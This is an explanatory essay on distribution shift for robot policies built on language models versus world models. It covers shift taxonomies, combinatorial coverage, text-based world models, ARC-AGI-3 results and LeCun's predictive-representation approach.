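# Distribution shift in language models and world models: new object arrangements, lighting and changed dynamics

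## What distribution shift means for a model that acts on objects

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which people later use it. For a program that labels photographs, it mostly means unfamiliar pictures. A model that moves objects faces more kinds of shift. A cube may be in a new place, the lamp may be off, or a bowl may be heavier than any in the training data. Robot controllers built from language models can perform much worse under such changes. Some researchers expect a smaller drop from world models, which predict how actions will change an environment. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the kind of change.

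The training distribution is the range of situations the training data comes from, together with how often each one occurs. The training support is every situation, or every value of a single factor such as lighting, that occurs in the data, regardless of frequency. A situation is in distribution if it falls inside the range that training covers and out of distribution if it falls outside. A distribution shift can also happen within the support, when the frequencies change. Suppose that 990 recordings out of 1,000 show a kitchen by day and ten show it by lamplight. Lamplight is within the training support, but a robot that works only at night still faces a distribution shift, because lamplight goes from 1% of the situations to all of them.

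Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the idea a compact form. A variable c, the context, stands for everything that distinguishes one version of an environment from another, and it stays fixed for the length of an attempt. Training draws contexts from one set, C_train, and testing draws them from another, C_test. A policy π is a model that maps what it observes, and often an instruction, to actions. Its generalisation gap is

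GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

where R is the average reward the policy earns over the contexts in the set. With a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure, a policy that succeeds in 95% of training contexts and 60% of test contexts has a gap of 35 points. The measure has an obvious weakness. An arm that flails at random fails everywhere, and its gap is zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore put performance on the test problem first and treat the gap as a supplement.

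Whether a task is "in distribution" also depends on the dataset it is compared with. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) compares a test task with recorded demonstrations, which may be a policy's whole pre-training data or only the narrower set used for later fine-tuning. A kitchen that appears in the pre-training data can therefore still be new relative to the fine-tuning data. Benchmarks also define the term differently. The robot benchmark *MESA* (2026) has a training set of 7,000 demonstrations covering 70 single-arm tasks, and even its test set labelled "in-distribution" has unseen distractor objects in every scene.

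### Four kinds of change

Let s be the physical state of a scene (where everything is and how it is moving), and let a be an action. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) use two functions to describe an environment. An observation function turns the state into an image, o = f_o(s). A transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the next state, s′ = f_t(s, a). Each attempt also has a starting state, so three things can change: how the state looks, where the attempt starts, and what actions do. The self-driving car in Kirk and colleagues' survey can face all three kinds of change, since another city changes the starting states, weather and time of day change the observations, and the road surface changes the transitions.

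**Appearance** shifts change the pixels but not the scene, as when someone swaps the lamp, lays a patterned cloth on the table or moves the camera. Gao and colleagues sort changes by whether an expert would now act differently, and an expert would not for changes in lighting, image blur, surface colour or camera pose. So when a policy fails under a new lamp, its old motion would still have worked. Moving the camera is a slightly harder case than swapping the lamp because it also changes which pixel corresponds to which point on the table, though the right arm motion stays the same.

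When the arrangement of objects changes, such as when a cube lies ten centimetres further left, the physics stays the same but the state is new. The arm has to reach somewhere else, so both the image and the correct action change. Ignoring irrelevant visual detail doesn't help a policy here. Single benchmarks often mix changes of state with purely visual changes. LIBERO-Plus, for example, alters seven aspects of simulated test scenes, including the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting pose.

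When the dynamics change, the transition function itself differs. If the bowl is heavier or the table is slippery, the same push has a different result. Gao and colleagues class changes in mass and friction as hidden, because the first image can be identical to one from training even though the robot needs to act differently. The robot can detect the change only by acting or from some other source of information. A modeller can include friction in the state and use one transition function for all surfaces, as Kirk and colleagues' formalism in effect does by making the context part of the state. Either way, the practical question is whether the training data contained more than one value of friction.

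Tests of changed dynamics have been scarcer than tests of changed states or observations. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the state, 29 the observations and 19 the dynamics, and only one varied the dynamics alone. Their explanation is that re-rendering a scene or rearranging its objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

In **recombination**, each factor has a familiar value but the combination is new. For example, training included this cube position and this bowl position, but never together. Unlike the other three, recombination concerns which values have occurred together, whatever the factors are. Handling such cases is called compositional generalisation, and the set of combinations absent from training is called the combinatorial gap. Kirk and colleagues call the corresponding test "combinatorial interpolation",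 as opposed to extrapolation, where at least one factor is outside its trained range.

The parts that recombine can be features of a scene or steps of a task. *MESA* has a separate test set for tasks that join known subtasks in ways absent from training. This set mixes familiar task structures that have new pairings of objects with longer sequences whose structure is new. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) separates the sources of failure by splitting the generalisation gap into a shift in the individual parts of instructions, a shift in how those parts combine, and a shift in the relation between context and action.

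### Five hundred scenes and fifty demonstrations

For example, a robot may have to put a cube into a bowl. The cube can start at any of ten positions on the left of the table, the bowl can be at any of ten on the right, and the room has five lighting settings, so there are 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 possible scenes. An operator records 50 demonstrations, each in one scene.

Fifty demonstrations are more than enough to cover every value of each factor. Each cube position can appear five times, each bowl position five times and each lighting setting ten times, so no single value is out of distribution. But 50 demonstrations can show at most 50 of the 500 possible scenes, or 10%. The other 450 or more scenes form the combinatorial gap.

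The gap widens quickly as factors are added. For N factors with k values each, covering every combination takes on the order of k^N changes to the scene, while covering every value takes only about kN (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*). Adding five table heights to the example turns the 500 scenes into 2,500. The same 50 demonstrations can still include every value of every factor, but they now cover only 2% of the scenes.

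Between covering the values and covering everything there are intermediate plans:

| What the demonstrations must include | Scenes needed | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value, several factors changing at once | 10 | 2% |
| Every single value, one factor changing at a time from a fixed starting scene | 23 | 4.6% |
| Every pair of values | 100 | 20% |
| Every combination | 500 | 100% |

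At least 100 demonstrations are needed because the cube and the bowl have 100 pairs of positions and each demonstration shows one pair. If the lighting rotates from scene to scene, the same 100 demonstrations also include every pairing of a position with a lighting condition. Engineers call such a plan a covering array, and *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* applies the idea to the parts of robot instructions. A covering array suits cases where factors interact mainly in pairs, which seems plausible here because the lighting does not affect the path from the cube to the bowl.

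The operator's choice of the 50 scenes matters as much as their number. Suppose that cube position 1 is always paired with bowl position 1, cube position 2 with bowl position 2, and so on. Because the two positions never vary independently, the rules "carry the cube to the bowl" and "carry the cube to the spot paired with its starting point" fit every demonstration equally well. A policy that has learned the second rule will drop the cube on bare table as soon as someone moves the bowl.

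Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, prove that the problem is general. In their traffic example, each car in the observed scenes is controlled by at most one signal. Under one rule, a car brakes if any of its signals shows "walk" for pedestrians or if a pedestrian in its path is crossing. A second rule replaces "any signal" with "an odd number of signals". Drivers do the opposite of what the rule requires 20% of the time. The two rules produce identical data in these scenes because "any" and "an odd number" are equivalent when a car has at most one signal. But if a car has two signals, both showing "walk", and nobody is crossing, the probability of braking is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. Telling the rules apart requires an assumption about how the mechanism works or data from the new kind of scene, since more data from the original scenes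 would not help. Going from one signal to two is a bigger change than pairing a known cube position with a known bowl position, but the same reasoning applies.

Policies do not necessarily fail in the gap, because training may still lead a network to the right rule. In the 2024 robot experiments by Gao, Xie and colleagues, a policy whose data deliberately varied the factors succeeded in 59 of 90 tests of recombination. A policy with the same amount of data from the new setting but no deliberate variation succeeded in 22. Without a large body of earlier robot recordings to start from, the first policy's score fell from 59 to 28. These policies are now old, but the results show that the size of the loss in the gap has to be measured, and that it depends on which scenes the operator chose and what the policy had learned before.

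The example simplifies positions to ten marks, but real positions are continuous. A cube halfway between two marks is in a new position, but this is harmless. A cube beyond the last mark requires extrapolation, a problem that covering more combinations does not fix.

### The models under comparison

A *large language model* continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Because it works only with text, it needs two other components to run a robot: one that describes the scene in words and another that turns the model's output into motion.

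A *vision-language model* (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. It can answer questions about a photograph of a table, and it can control a robot arm indirectly. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, cite Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which plans the task, then writes and runs code to control the arm.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy built by further training a VLM to output motor commands. Kadam and Parsa write its input as o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t], where I_t is the camera images, ℓ_t is a language instruction and q_t is the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. A VLA usually outputs a chunk of several future actions, which the robot carries out before it queries the model again.

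A *world model* predicts how the environment will change, usually given an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) formalises it as p(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t), the probability of the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the present state and the action. The paper also notes that in reinforcement learning the term often means just a learned transition function with a reward predictor, while elsewhere it includes general-purpose simulators that support causal and counterfactual reasoning. In either sense, a world model does not choose actions itself, so something else has to turn its predictions into behaviour, such as a planner that tries out candidate actions inside the model.

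A *world-action model* (WAM) is a robot policy that learns to predict future observations and actions together, written p(O_{t+1:t+k}, A_t | o_t, ℓ_t) in Kadam and Parsa's notation. It usually starts from a video generator. The future observations may be frames or, as in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), learned representations of them. WAMs are becoming harder to distinguish from vision-language-action models (VLAs), because several VLAs now also predict future images or representations. Kadam and Parsa suggest a working distinction based on whether a model prioritizes understanding, as VLAs do, or dynamics, as WAMs do.

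Of a VLA's inputs, only the images I_t carry information about lighting. The instruction and the joint angles are the same at noon and at dusk. For a system that works from text alone, a change of lighting is not well defined unless somebody writes it into the description. Lighting can affect such a system indirectly if a captioning program mislabels a dark scene, but the language model then receives only a wrong word. Kirk and colleagues had the same difficulty with text-based games, where they were unsure what would count as a change of observation. Failures under new lighting are therefore evidence about VLMs and VLAs, but provide little evidence about language models as such. Words can describe changes in arrangement, recombination and dynamics ("the bowl is now on the left", "the table is icy"), so these shifts are well defined for text-only systems too.

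### Three claims in one

The statement that world models generalise better than language-based systems bundles together three claims, each with its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that a robot policy that learns to predict the future succeeds more often under new lighting or new layouts than a similar policy that does not. The test is to compare the success rates of two policies with the same data and the same pretrained network, only one of which has the prediction task. Kadam and Parsa find that such controlled comparisons are rare, and only two of the 22 main vision-language-action models (VLAs) they tabulate predict future observations.

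A model can also be evaluated on how accurately it predicts in new situations, measured by the distance between predicted and real outcomes for unfamiliar arrangements, combinations or physics. This evaluation doesn't require a policy.

The last is about *new multi-step solutions*: the system completes a task that calls for a sequence of steps absent from its training.

Any of these can hold without the others. Learning to predict video may improve a policy's internal features even if the predicted video is poor, so a policy could be robust without predicting accurately. Some designs, such as the Unified Video Action model in Kadam and Parsa's survey, can skip video generation altogether when choosing actions. Accurate prediction also does not guarantee a working plan. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million sequences, and a planner that samples a few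 thousand may never try one that works. Errors also accumulate over long predictions. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 steps of a prediction will be right only about 36% of the time.

New multi-step solutions may also come from systems with no learned world model of the scene. *OpenRUA* (2026) compares multi-step robot tasks whose templates occur in the training data with tasks whose templates do not. RLDX-1, a learned policy, completed 21.3% of the familiar tasks and 5.0% of the unfamiliar ones. An agent that operated the robot without any learned robot policy completed 26.3% and 28.1%, respectively. The agent did no worse on unfamiliar templates but still failed more than 70% of the tasks, so the difficulty of carrying out several steps in a row is separate from the difficulty of a new task.

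*OpenRUA* also reports that a learned policy succeeded 0.2% of the time on 16 multi-step tasks outside its training data. After further training on demonstrations of those tasks, it reached 42.1%. The tasks were no easier, but the training data now covered them. A test of whether a policy can find new solutions therefore has to keep the test tasks out of the training data.

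## The view that broad training data is enough

The most direct answer to distribution shift is to train a robot on more kinds of situations, until its training covers the ones it encounters in use. If a policy fails under lamplight or in unfamiliar kitchens, engineers record demonstrations under lamplight or in a hundred different kitchens. On this view, they don't have to add a component that predicts the future or hand-design knowledge about objects, because a large enough network will learn whatever regularities the data contains, including how things move.

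The case for this view is strong. Neural networks are usually reliable on data like their training data and unpredictable on anything else, so broadening the training data is safer than hoping they will behave well outside it. In *OpenRUA*, for example, a learned policy almost never completed the test tasks until its training included them. With broad data, designers also don't have to guess which changes will occur. An engineer has to think of lighting before building in an allowance for it, whereas robots that record in many homes capture differences in lighting along with scuffed floors, half-open drawers and everything else that varies there.

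The combinatorial gap doesn't necessarily refute the argument for broad training data, because the data need not include every combination. The argument requires enough independent variation that the general rule ("carry the cube to the bowl") fits the data better than any shortcut. The network should then handle the missing combinations, but whether it does depends partly on what it learned before training on robot data.

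### How a language model becomes a robot policy

A vision-language model cuts an image into patches, converts each patch into a vector and passes these vectors to a language model alongside the vectors for words. On its own, it outputs only words. The method for turning its output into motion dates from RT-2, a 2023 model whose developers coined the term "vision-language-action" to describe it. According to Kadam and Parsa, RT-2 represented robot actions as text tokens and was trained further on a mixture of robot recordings and web data, so that it learned to control a robot while retaining what it had learned about images.

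Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VLANeXt Family*, rebuilt this design as the starting point for more than 500 experiments. They reused tokens that rarely occur in text to represent motor values. They scaled each number in a motor command to between −1 and 1 and divided that range into 256 equal bins, so the model can choose an action in the same way it chooses the next word. The bins are fine enough for most work. If an arm can move at most 5 cm in either direction per step, one bin is about 0.4 mm wide. Speed is the bigger problem, because the model generates tokens one at a time. With seven numbers per command and eight commands planned together, it has to produce 56 tokens before the arm can start. Kadam and Parsa list RT-2 at one to three cycles per second and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, at about six.

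Most leading systems now use *flow matching*, which produces all the numbers together. Let A be a chunk of actions from a demonstration, ε random noise of the same shape, and τ a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two,

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

and asks a network v to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, by minimising the average of

‖v(A_τ, τ, o_t) − (A − ε)‖²

where o_t is what the robot currently observes. At run time the network starts from fresh noise and follows its own predicted directions. With ten steps, each one adds 0.1 × v to the current chunk, and after the tenth the noise has become a motion.

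Flow matching can produce different motions from different noise, which is useful when there are several right answers. Suppose half the operators steered the arm to the left of a mug and half to the right. A network that minimises the squared error of a single predicted path will learn the average and steer the arm into the mug, while flow matching can reproduce either detour. Flow matching is also fast. π0, a 2024 flow-matching model, computes a chunk of actions in about 73 milliseconds and controls a robot at up to 50 commands per second. Its accuracy advantage is less clear. On the spatial tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of table-top manipulation, Wu and colleagues measured 74.6% success with bins, 80.0% with flow matching and 85.4% with plain regression. They still chose flow matching because it overtook regression after they had improved the rest of the model.

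Image-text pretraining mainly helps the robot recognize what it sees. When Wu and colleagues changed only the pretrained model, success on the same LIBERO tasks ranged from 69.8% with PaliGemma to 95.8% with Qwen3-VL-4B, a more capable model, and the ranking stayed the same when the test scenes were altered. Pretrained knowledge is easy to damage, however. Kadam and Parsa note that attaching an untrained action module can degrade the model's knowledge of images and words, because the module's large early errors feed back into the pretrained network. One remedy, called knowledge insulation, blocks that feedback and lets the pretrained part learn from action tokens instead.

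Captions and photographs contain no motor commands, which limits what they can teach a model about moving things. The developers of π0.5, a model that cleans kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training, removed parts of its training data to measure each part's contribution. Kadam and Parsa report that recordings from other robots and other environments were important for success in new homes. Web data helped mainly with objects that the robot recordings lacked, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. This is a useful correction to the coverage view, because even a very large set of captioned photographs doesn't replace robot recordings from many homes.

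### How varied data teaches a policy what to ignore

Suppose an operator records the cube-and-bowl task under a single lamp. The bowl always casts a shadow on the same side, and a network can find the bowl by its shadow just as well as by its rim. If the operator now moves the lamp between recordings, the shadow stops being a reliable guide. Any weight the network puts on it raises the training error, and training reduces that weight. In symbols, if s is the arrangement of objects, L the lighting and a the correct action, then

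P(a | s, L) = P(a | s)

A network that fits demonstrations recorded under many lighting conditions has to give the same action for very different images of the same object arrangement, so nobody has to specify that lighting is irrelevant.

This works only if lighting varies independently of the task, just as the cube and bowl positions must vary independently of each other. Extra inputs can also create shortcuts. Kadam and Parsa report that policies trained on long image histories may rely on cues that don't cause the correct action, and Wu and colleagues found that adding past frames slightly reduced success.

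A policy can't learn to ignore the camera's position the way it ignores lighting, so training on varied viewpoints has to teach it to work out from each image where things are on the table. Changing the robot's body makes a bigger difference, because the same motion needs different commands on different arms. Developers keep these incompatible commands apart by telling the model which robot it controls, for instance through a text prompt or through a learned marker for each dataset, as in the model X-VLA. Pooling data from different robots therefore gives the policy more rooms and objects to learn from, but doesn't teach it to disregard its body.

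Training sets have grown larger and more varied. RT-1, a predecessor of RT-2, learned from about 130,000 recorded attempts on 13 robots of one type, and tests of it already showed that diversity mattered more than volume. The Open X-Embodiment collection then pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. π0 used about 10,000 hours, LingBot-VLA about 20,000, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 added 20,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint. In the reported results for LingBot-VLA, performance improved steadily as the data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign that the gains had stopped.

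It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from broader data coverage, because the models also changed in other ways. SimVLA, a half-billion-parameter model with no robot pretraining, matched far larger models when trained with a standardised procedure. Its developers argue that many reported gains are hard to separate from differences in training procedure. A clearer counterexample comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained only on unaltered LIBERO scenes, yet beat the previous best on LIBERO-Plus by 14.3 percentage points. Because the training scenes were no broader, the gain must have come from something else, such as the stronger pretrained model or the design of the policy.

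The coverage view is also hard to test in practice. Kadam and Parsa found that a large share of papers either describe their training data in incompatible units or don't quantify it. Without knowing what a policy was trained on, researchers can't tell whether a "new" kitchen was outside the range of its training data.

### Dynamics learned from text

The argument so far concerns policies that copy demonstrations. A stronger version is that a language model can also learn dynamics without being designed to. A transcript of an interaction alternates between actions and their results, so a model that predicts the text that follows an action is predicting what the action will do.

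Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in five text environments in *From Word to World* (2026). Three have fixed rules and a limited number of states: ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (school-science experiments) and TextWorld (a text adventure). The other two, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (which returns the outputs of software tools), are far more open-ended. The world model receives the history of actions and responses plus the latest action, then outputs the next response and whether the task is complete.

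The team generated training data by running GPT-4o in the environments, with 40,000 attempts in each of the three rule-bound ones and 70,000 in WebShop, and kept the failed attempts. StableToolBench came with 160,000 single-turn samples. The team then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on this data.

Large general models could predict some of the dynamics before any fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state of ALFWorld word for word 65% of the time, and 77% with three examples in its prompt. Adding more examples soon stopped helping. Fine-tuning helped much more, and the small Qwen model reached 99.9%. So language models can learn these dynamics from text, but they did best when trained on them directly.

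Accurate single steps don't guarantee accurate long rollouts. To test these, the researchers let an agent complete a task inside the world model and then replayed its actions in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is

CR = (success rate of the replayed actions) / (success rate when the agent works in the real environment directly)

A ratio of 1 means that plans made in the simulation work as often as plans made in reality. With GPT-4o as the shopper, 29.4% of attempts succeeded in the real WebShop, but only 16.5% did when it shopped in Qwen's simulation and the researchers replayed the purchases, which gives a ratio of 0.56. The averages over seven agents were better:

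| Environment | Exact next-state predictions (Qwen) | Consistency ratio, Qwen | Consistency ratio, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| StableToolBench | 48.9% | single-turn | single-turn |

TextWorld shows why both measures are needed. Plans from the simulated TextWorld nearly always worked in the real one, so most of the simulation's wording errors must have been harmless. If they had all been real errors, and independent, a 20-step rollout at 70.6% accuracy per step would be entirely right about once in a thousand attempts. In WebShop the errors do matter, because search results depend on a catalogue that the model can't reproduce from memory. When the simulation started with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, which suggests that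 the model had learned how the shop works but didn't know its products.

The ratio compares success rates, not sequences of events, and it is not very informative about agents that rarely succeed. For example, GPT-4o-mini has a perfect ratio of 1.00 in ALFWorld because it succeeded 7.69% of the time in both conditions.

Li and colleagues tested distribution shift in ALFWorld with altered layouts and new types of room, and the replayed plans succeeded about as often as agents in the real environment did. This is encouraging, but the test is easier than it sounds because the world model receives the simulator's description of the starting state, so a new room is still presented as a list in a familiar format. A robot would have to work out what is in the room from camera images.

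A change in the agent's behaviour was harder to handle. The training data came from GPT-4o, a fairly competent player, and weaker agents do odd things that lead to states GPT-4o seldom visits. To cover more of these states, the researchers retrained the SciWorld model on 4,000 attempts split evenly among four agents and compared it with a model trained on the same number by GPT-4o alone. For four agents that neither model had seen in training, the average ratio was 0.91 with the mixed data, up from 0.83 with the GPT-4o data. The ratio rose most for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.49 to 0.81, but fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.92 to 0.82.

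The average overstates the benefit because it gives each agent's ratio equal weight, so GPT-4o-mini counts as much as the others even though it completes only 12.6% of the real tasks. The share of replayed attempts that succeeded rose only from 33.3% to 33.7% across the four unseen agents. Training on broader behaviour clearly helped the agent whose behaviour differed most from GPT-4o's, but for the group as a whole it mostly changed where the errors occurred. Four agents and one environment are too few to conclude much more.

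The amount of data needed also depends on the environment. About 20,000 attempts were enough to model the rule-bound environments, but the WebShop model kept improving up to about 70,000, and the StableToolBench model was still improving at 160,000. A physical kitchen has more in common with the last two, so covering it may take a lot of data. An imperfect model can still be useful. When GPT-4o used the WebShop model to check a purchase before paying, its success rate rose from 29.4% to as much as 34.9%.

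### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

A model can make good predictions even if it has learned the underlying rules poorly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models proposed legal turns almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that those turns implied, it contained physically impossible streets. When they forced detours by replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one at 1% of the steps, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

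These were small models from 2024 trained only on directions, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. The result also fits the coverage view better than it may seem to, because the fragile models had trained on efficient routes, which rarely pass through the places where a driver ends up after a detour. A model trained on random walks through the same streets handled detours much better. Similarly, in SciWorld, a model trained on a competent player did badly when a clumsy one took over. A world model built from expert demonstrations is therefore likely to be weakest just after a robot makes a mistake, when accurate predictions matter most.

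The follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), is harder to reconcile with the coverage view. Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data to predict the force on each planet. This should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law of gravitation, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance. But the formula that best described the model's predictions made no physical sense, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems. The model had apparently learned many local regularities that together reproduce orbits, but not the law that generates them.

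Someone who thinks broad training data is enough could answer that the network was trained to predict positions, not to learn a physical law, and that it succeeded. If the robot will only face situations like those in training, local regularities are enough, and adding force measurements to the training data might also fix the failure on the new task. I find only half of this argument persuasive.

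Broad training data is enough for tests that stay within the trained range. But when the physics changes, as on a heavier planet or a slippery table, a collection of local regularities may no longer apply, even though a general law still does.

### Games with unstated rules

The most striking recent evidence that language models can handle unfamiliar dynamics comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games run by the non-profit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan a solution. The scored games are not public, so a model can't recall their rules.

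The best score of any leading model was 0.50% in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These percentages measure efficiency as well as success, because a player loses points for taking more actions than a typical human.

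Astra kept notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should come next, using a shorthand it invented for each game. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including one that checked its predictions against what happened. It therefore built an explicit model of the game's dynamics while playing. This supports the claim that a language model can work out new rules without a purpose-built predictor. It is weaker support for coverage in the strict sense, because the rules were new and Astra learned them by acting.

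Astra also has a much higher score, 99.9%, and the two figures have caused a dispute. A *harness* is the program that connects a model to a game and controls how much of the past the model can see. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

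ARC Prize now reports both conditions. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep, while the Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that early coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Memory made more difference than extra thinking, since Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

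Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics who attribute the record to heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's description doesn't support this, since the adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations but supplies no hints about the games. The Standard score is the right one for comparing companies, but the adapter score is at least as informative about whether a model can infer unfamiliar rules, because a robot's designers would be unlikely to erase its memory after every movement.

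Later models have scored at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. Two harnesses are in use, so these scores shouldn't be compared directly with the earlier 62.7%. The ability is far from universal among language models. Muse Spark Open, released by Meta in October, scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test without interaction, and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3.

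None of this shows whether such a model could handle objects under changed conditions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games, like real tasks, require a model to deal with novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt. But the games isolate abstract reasoning, and handling objects takes more than that. The model receives each frame as text, so it never has to find a glass bowl in poor light. The rules are deterministic, so one trial shows what an action does, whereas two pushes on the same cup can have different results. The game also pauses while the model reasons, but a robot holding a slipping cup has only a fraction of a second to respond. The robot also needs to know how hard to grip, which it can't work out just from knowing that the cup is slippery.

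## The view that a model should predict the consequences of actions

A robot that pushes a block to the left edge of a table today may have to push it to the right edge tomorrow. The goal is different, but the block slides in the same way. Advocates of world models argue that because the same physical rules apply whatever the goal, a model that has learned what a push does should still be useful when the task changes, while a policy that has memorised which push to make may not be.

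Learning to predict the results of actions can take less data than learning which action to choose for every goal. As a rough example, suppose the block can be at any of 100 positions, the goal can be at any of the same 100, and the arm can push in eight directions. A policy has to learn the right push for about 10,000 pairs of position and goal. A model of the dynamics has to learn the results of only 800 pushes (100 positions times eight directions), because the goal doesn't affect how the block slides. The robot still has to find a series of pushes that moves the block to the goal, but it can search for one inside the model without collecting more data.

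The arithmetic slightly understates what policies can do, because a policy that takes the goal as an input can sometimes handle pairings absent from its training, as the robots of Gao, Xie and colleagues often did. The world model is also vulnerable to changes in dynamics. For example, if someone waxes the table, all 800 results may be out of date.

### LeCun's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) by Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta. He notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machine-learning systems need so many examples that even the rarest combination of situations comes up in training. He argues that people learn faster because they have a model of how the world works. A learner who has never taken a bend too fast can predict that the car would skid, but a self-driving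 system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to discover this. LeCun also suggests that the brain has a single world model, which it reconfigures for each task, so that whatever it learns in one task is available in the others.

The agent he proposes has two ways of acting. In Mode-1, a policy maps the current state directly to an action, much as a VLA does. In Mode-2, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the states that would follow, adds up their costs and adjusts the sequence until the total is low. It then carries out the first action or the first few and plans again. Mode-2 is slow, so the agent can later train a Mode-1 policy to reproduce the plans it found.

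LeCun argues that an agent with an objective is more robust than one with a fixed behaviour, because it can look for another way to reach its objective when an unexpected condition would make a fixed behaviour wrong. This depends on the agent's predictions staying accurate under the new conditions. LeCun agrees with the coverage view that varied training data matters, and accepts that the quality of a world model will depend heavily on it, but he disagrees about what a model should learn from that variety.

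LeCun's idea of a world model also differs from video generation. A clip of a car approaching a fork in the road has many plausible continuations. The car could turn left or right, and every leaf on the roadside trees could move a little differently. A video generator has to generate all of these details. LeCun wants a model to predict a representation of the future that is as informative as possible but still easy to predict. It could leave out the leaves and use an extra variable to represent which way the car turns. The model should also take proposed actions as an input. A generator that accepts only a text prompt can show a block moving, but a robot can't use it to find out what a particular push would do.

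LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which has raised $1.03 billion. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, AMI plans to build world models that predict the results of actions, ignore unpredictable sensor noise and work with representations. This is close to what he proposed in 2022. He gave no date for the first model. In Paris in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more by watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

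LeCun agrees that language models are becoming very good at writing code, but he denies that they will lead to human-level intelligence. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 count against the broadest form of this scepticism, but they don't settle the narrower question of physical skill. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, give the example of how a gripper touches a piece of cloth, which is hard to describe both briefly and precisely in text.

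### Planning with predicted representations

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, put a small version of the idea into practice, with LeCun as a co-author. Their model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), so it predicts the learned representation of the next image. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. An encoder turns the camera image o_t into a list of 192 numbers, called an embedding:

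z_t = enc(o_t)

A predictor then estimates the embedding of the next image, given an action:

ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t)

Training minimises ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖², the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the actual next image. The model never has to generate the image itself. The embedding is almost 800 times smaller than a 224 × 224 colour image, which contains about 150,000 numbers.

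The encoder can minimise this loss by giving every image the same embedding. Every prediction is then perfect, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this failure collapse. LeWorldModel avoids it by adding a second term to the loss, which pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction. This term penalises identical embeddings because they have no spread.

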